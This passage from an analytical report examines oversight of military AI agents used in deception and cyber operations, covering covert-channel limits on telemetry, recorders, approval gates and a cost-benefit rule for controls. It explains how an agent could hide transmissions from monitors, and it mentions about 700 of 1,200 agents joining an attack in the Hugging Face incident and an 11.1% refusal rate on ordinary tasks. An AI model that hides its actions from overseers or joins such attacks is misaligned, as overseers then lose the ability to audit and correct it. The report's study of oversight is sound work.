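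The limit exists because the enemy can average the power he receives over all the slots and check whether it is higher than noise alone would produce. The average noise power typically differs from its true value by about 1.4% over 10,000 slots and 0.14% over a million. The signal has to stay within that variation, so a sender that uses a hundred times as many slots must cut its power in each to a tenth. The data a faint signal carries in each slot is roughly proportional to its power, so the total data sent rises by a factor of 100 × 1/10 = 10.

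Let *α* be the probability that the enemy raises a false alarm, and *β* the probability that he misses a real transmission. The sender stays hidden if, whatever test the enemy uses:

*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *ε*

An enemy who ignored his receiver and guessed would have *α* + *β* = 1, so a small *ε* means that listening barely helps him. This *ε* is the same tolerance that the commander chooses in the two-view condition. If the sender exceeds the square-root limit, then over enough slots either the enemy will almost certainly detect the transmission or the receiver won't be able to read the message reliably. Sending faster and repeating the message doesn't get around the limit. Spread spectrum, a military technique that spreads a signal thinly over many frequencies, doesn't either, since a band a hundred times wider also carries only ten times as much.

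To estimate roughly what this means for telemetry, suppose a drone transmits over a band one megahertz wide, which gives it about two million slots a second. Its own side and the enemy receive equal noise, and *ε* is 0.05. Under the power limit in the proof, the drone could send at most about 5.3 kilobytes in a day, or ten log entries of 512 bytes. An agent that acts once a second produces 86,400 entries a day. After 100 days, the drone could have sent about 100 entries out of 8.6 million.

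Full live telemetry is therefore impossible for this drone. It could instead send 32-byte hashes of its stored log, so overseers could check the log when the drone returned. But even one hash an hour would exceed the limit after about 47 days, because the total sent at a steady rate grows faster than √*n*. One hash a day would stay within the limit for years.

The result also helps overseers. Bash and colleagues note that a sender cannot hide from a listener whose channel has no noise. A recorder wired to the agent's own transmitter has almost no noise, so the agent could not hide a faint radio signal from it. The agent might still hide a message inside an approved one.

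### When the square-root law does not apply

The law assumes that the enemy knows how strong the noise is and when a transmission might happen. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015), in *Hiding Information in Noise*, describe several situations in which the sender can do better than the law allows.

| Situation | Effect on hidden data | Can an army rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The background noise varies unpredictably | A steady rate becomes possible | Only if the enemy cannot measure the noise well |
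| The enemy doesn't know when to listen | The sender can hide more than usual | Yes, for short and irregular reports |
| The enemy permits ordinary messages | A steady rate becomes possible | Often, on a busy computer network |
| Friendly jammers add noise | A steady rate may become possible | Only where jamming doesn't itself attract attention |

*Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) adds that a steady rate is possible if the enemy does not know the characteristics of his own channel. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, a channel that carries information in the timing of items in a queue, provided the two sides share a long enough secret key. Researchers have also extended the analysis to broadcast, jammed and quantum channels, according to *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels*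 (2023).

The original proof also requires the sender and receiver to share a secret in advance, such as a list of the slots they will use. An army would normally load the secret before launch, because exchanging keys over a channel the enemy is watching would reveal that someone wanted to communicate. If the receiver hears the sender better than the enemy does, they don't need the secret, and the limit is also higher. If the enemy's noise were 100 times stronger than the receiver's, the drone in the example could send about 1,000 entries a day, which is still only about 1% of its log.

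An agent inside a busy enemy network can hide its reports more easily than a drone in an empty sea, because it can put them in traffic that the enemy expects to see. But it needs a good model of that traffic, and an enemy with a better model may still detect the reports.

### Units that switch off their own tracking

Armies already give up some knowledge of their own forces to avoid detection. Under emission control, they limit radio and other signals so that enemy sensors have less to find. According to an Army training guide quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools* (2025), artillery can hit the source of a signal eight minutes after the enemy identifies it.

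One of the signals comes from the US Army's Joint Battle Command-Platform, which shows commanders where their vehicles are. Its transceivers transmit continuously when switched on. In *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (2025), Army captain McGovern advises units to turn them on only during reporting windows. He acknowledges that commanders will then have less control and fewer updates, and that continuous tracking makes troops less likely to fire on their own side. He thinks strict silence generally suits defence and logistics better than an attack, where units must coordinate constantly.

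During a 1988 exercise in Germany, the 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles about 150 kilometres in 42 hours under radio listening silence. Military police and staff teams at refuelling and maintenance halts directed the vehicles and passed on only necessary reports. An uncrewed vessel could similarly hand over its log at a dock or meeting point without transmitting.

McGovern also tells units to avoid predictable transmissions. This conflicts with the hourly heartbeat entries that overseers use to check whether a log is complete. The recorder can still write an entry every hour but transmit at irregular times, which it and the receiver derive in advance from their shared secret. Overseers must then wait longer before treating silence as a fault.

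This evidence concerns crewed ground vehicles, and McGovern offers advice rather than measurements. It shows that losing live tracking can be acceptable to a military. An agent that goes silent needs a recorder to provide the account that a tank crew can give after turning off its transceiver.

### Delay and refusals

The policy gate can decide a routine request almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from requests that need a human. Whether the delay matters depends on how long the task would otherwise take. Eubank said an agent could do six months of an officer's work in two days. If that job needed 100 approvals and the agent waited 15 minutes for each, the approvals would add 25 hours. The agent would finish in about three days, still roughly 60 times as fast as the officer.

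The same 15 minutes could be useless against an intruder who is already searching the network. The Vanguard USA reported that the Army wants Project Griffin to act on threats without a human operator having to get to a keyboard immediately. Pugh said the project is premised on thousands of autonomous attacks. If 2,000 attacks each prompted one request and an officer spent three minutes on each, the officer would need 100 hours. To defend at that speed, officers have to approve types of decoy and their limits beforehand.

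A refusal can do more than delay the mission. Jing's system refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks. At that rate, an agent with ten necessary tasks would have a 31% chance of completing them all without a refusal, assuming refusals are independent. A refusal halfway through might also expose the agent. If the gate lets it enter an enemy server but then blocks it from deleting the record of its login, the enemy may find the record.

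The agent should therefore request every foreseeable permission for a task before it starts. An officer can then reject the whole task before the agent has anything to conceal. The agent should also have a safe way to withdraw in case it needs a permission it didn't foresee.

### More people, a valuable record and a larger staff

American doctrine tells planners to limit a deception to the people who need to know about it, as Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, explain. Oversight adds approvers, lawyers, custodians and auditors. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of *m* people does is:

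1 − 0.995ᵐ

The risk is 4.9% for 10 people and 14% for 30. The army can reduce it by giving each person less information. Someone who holds a share of an escrow key doesn't need to know which operation the key protects, and a custodian can lend a mailbox without learning why the enemy officer matters. Approvers and auditors do need the details, so the number of people in those roles matters most.

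The log can also reveal the operation. Intruders have used access meant for friends before, as in Greece. Storing the log on a drone avoids transmissions, and encrypting it protects it from an enemy who captures the drone. But if the drone sinks and there is no other copy, overseers lose the log.

Staffing may be the most constant burden. Keeping two people at a single custody post at all hours takes a staff of about ten, roughly as many as worked on all of Task Force Lexington in August 2026. Custody staff need clearances and training, so the army would have to take many of them from other secret work.

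Some of this burden would exist without oversight. NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, requires friendly forces to be able to check the effects of a deception. A commander would therefore collect some of the telemetry anyway, to find out whether the enemy believed the story. The US Army's tactics manual, which they quote, says that deception takes time and material and carries risk, but is "almost always worth the costs". Only the additional burden of controlling the deception should count against the limits.

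### Four missions compared

No published trial appears to measure how much these limits hinder military agents, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on how the designs work. In the table, "telemetry" includes the escrowed copy.

| Mission | Separation of duties | Audit exemption | Out-of-band telemetry | Human custody | What remains if a design fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys on one's own network | Cheap with advance approval | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Shut down the decoys and count the servers |
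| Agent inside an adversary's network | Costly | Unworkable on the enemy's machines | Cheap if controlled from home; costly or unworkable if not | Costly, and unworkable for stolen accounts | Records at the army's end, narrow targets and a short mission |
| Silent uncrewed vessel | Cheap before launch; unworkable for live approvals | Cheap | Live: unworkable; stored: cheap | Cheap if it uses no false identities | A sealed recorder, occasional hashes and inspection on return |
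| Online persona | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Costly for large numbers | Fewer personas, or pools of accounts that humans own |

Decoys are the easiest case because the army owns the network, the sensors and the register. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that an Army exercise explored how to lure and manipulate hostile AI agents and combine those tactics with automated defences. The main difficulty is speed, because a decoy meant to fool another agent may have to respond within seconds and so needs approval in advance.

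For an agent inside an enemy's network, the most important choice is where the model runs. If it runs on the army's own machines, the army can record its commands there without adding traffic that the enemy could notice, but if the whole agent runs on the enemy's machines, every report it sends back adds such traffic. The army could rehearse that kind of mission on a copy of the network and record the rehearsal, but the agent might behave differently on the real network.

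The vessel can't ask for approval without transmitting, so before it leaves, officers must approve its route, its means of concealment and the conditions for ending the mission. Its stored log will reach overseers too late for a commander to stop a mistake.

An online persona can tolerate slow decisions, because people often take hours to answer a message. The broker can copy every message at home, where the enemy cannot see the copy. Custody is the main burden, and it may limit how many personas the army can run.

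### A break-even rule

A commander could compare costs and benefits with a simple rule. Let *p*₀ be the chance of hidden misconduct during a mission without the limit, and *p*₁ the chance with it. *H* is the harm that hidden misconduct would do, and *V* is the mission value that the limit costs, including the risk that someone steals the record. The limit is worth having if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *V*

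As an illustration, suppose a successful mission is worth 100 points and a recorder lowers the chance of success from 80% to 75%, so *V* is 5 points. Suppose also that hidden misconduct would subtract 1,000 points and that the recorder prevents 90% of it.

| Chance of hidden misconduct without the recorder | Harm avoided, in points | Value lost, in points | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 5 | No |
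| 0.56% | 5 | 5 | Break-even |
| 2% | 18 | 5 | Yes |
| 10% | 90 | 5 | Yes |

The answer depends mainly on the first column, which nobody knows for military agents. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, but they influenced one another and worked under unusual conditions, so that share is not an estimate for a military mission. Eubank's statement that none of the Army's agents had strayed suggests a lower rate, but as The Vanguard USA relayed it, he did not say how many missions they had completed.

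To be 95% confident that the chance of misconduct on a mission is below 0.56%, an army would need about 540 independent missions without misconduct, and checks certain to detect any that occurred. If its checks caught only half of all misconduct, it would need nearly 1,100 missions with none detected. If the army removed the recorder because misconduct seemed rare, it would lose its best means of finding out whether misconduct was still rare.

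If the recorder lost 20 points instead of 5, the break-even chance would rise from 0.56% to 2.2%. Each added control also saves less than the one before. If a first control cut misconduct from 2% to 0.2%, a second that removed 90% of the rest would save only 1.8 points, so it would be worth adding only if it lost fewer points than that.

Overseers should set *H*, as they set δ in the two-view condition, because the harm would fall on others and not on the commander. The rule doesn't apply to deceptions that target Congress or the public. American doctrine forbids these, and the value of a mission cannot justify an exception.

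### The costs that nobody has measured

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point give one reason *V* is so hard to estimate. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), they say that no current benchmark attempts to measure how an agent manages operations security over a long campaign, weighs results against the risk that the enemy identifies the attacker, or decides when using a tool would reveal too much about that tool.

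Existing tests can show whether an agent broke into a network, but not whether an extra report each hour would have let the defenders catch it on the tenth day. The institute's paper is an expert analysis based on three months of weekly discussions and a review of other research, and it reports no experiment. Some of its evidence on what agents cannot do comes from models that newer ones have since surpassed. Even if newer agents were much better at multi-day intrusions, the tests would still not measure how extra reporting affects the risk of detection.

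An army could start to fill the gap by running the same simulated campaign with and without a limit, against defenders who search for the agent. It would compare how often the mission succeeded, how soon the defenders noticed the agent and how much misconduct went unrecorded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,100 runs with the limit and 1,100 without. That many runs is feasible for software agents in a simulation but not for ships at sea.

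The exposure caused by radio transmissions may be easier to measure. McGovern describes sensors at the Army's National Training Center that can map a unit's emissions, and he wants the Army to collect data there on the benefits and drawbacks of emission control. The same sensors could show how much more visible a drone becomes when it sends a hash once a day or once an hour.

### Whether to loosen the guardrails

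Army Cyber Command intends to give its agents more freedom as they prove themselves. DefenseScoop reported that in August 2026 Eubank said humans were responsible for all risk and called the balance a "delicate dance" because the agents move so much faster than they do. By October, the command was monitoring and retraining agents and gradually expanding what they could do, according to MeriTalk. Pugh argued on the same panel that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears."

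Serious arguments support this approach. Armies also give new soldiers more responsibility as they gain experience, and an agent that must always ask permission may lose to an enemy's agent that never does. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a related dilemma in which organisations without suitable rules must either deploy agents they cannot adequately oversee or wait while adversaries face no comparable constraint. Good rules require experience from real operations, which an army cannot gain without deploying the agents.

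On the stricter view, an agent that overseers cannot audit should not conceal anything. Sahoo does not propose that ban, but his framework comes close to it in practice. If an agent misses a scheduled checkpoint or nobody confirms the checkpoint, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. If his overall measure of human control falls below 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the agent may take no autonomous action. Deleting an enemy's log is hard to reverse, so an agent out of contact would not be allowed to do it.

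A strong argument for the stricter view is that a commander should trust an agent based on what it has done, and an agent that hides its actions without leaving a record provides no evidence of that. A thousand missions without a known violation would be weak evidence of good behavior if nobody could have detected a violation. Even against an enemy without such limits, an army needs to know whether its own agent attacked the right target.

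Sahoo's checkpoint rule, though, if applied literally, would rule out much of what a silent vessel does, even if the vessel brought back a perfect log. So the two sides disagree partly about whether an audit can wait. A late audit may be enough for harm that an army can repair, but not for an attack that could shut down a hospital, which the agent should not carry out without live contact.

Commanders could require fewer approvals while keeping the same records. Suppose an agent has completed 540 audited missions without misconduct. The army might let it delete routine log entries without asking an officer, while the recorder still copies each entry first. If violations then appeared, the army could require approval again. The army should restart the mission count when it changes the model or gives the agent new tools, because the earlier missions tested a different system.

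An agent like the one the Army wants for ECHOTRIBBLE would be the hardest case. It would report as little as possible and destroy itself after each mission, so even 540 successful missions might leave no usable evidence of how it behaved. The Army could loosen the agent's limits only on the basis of rehearsals, and would have to assume the agent behaves the same way on real missions, when nobody can check.
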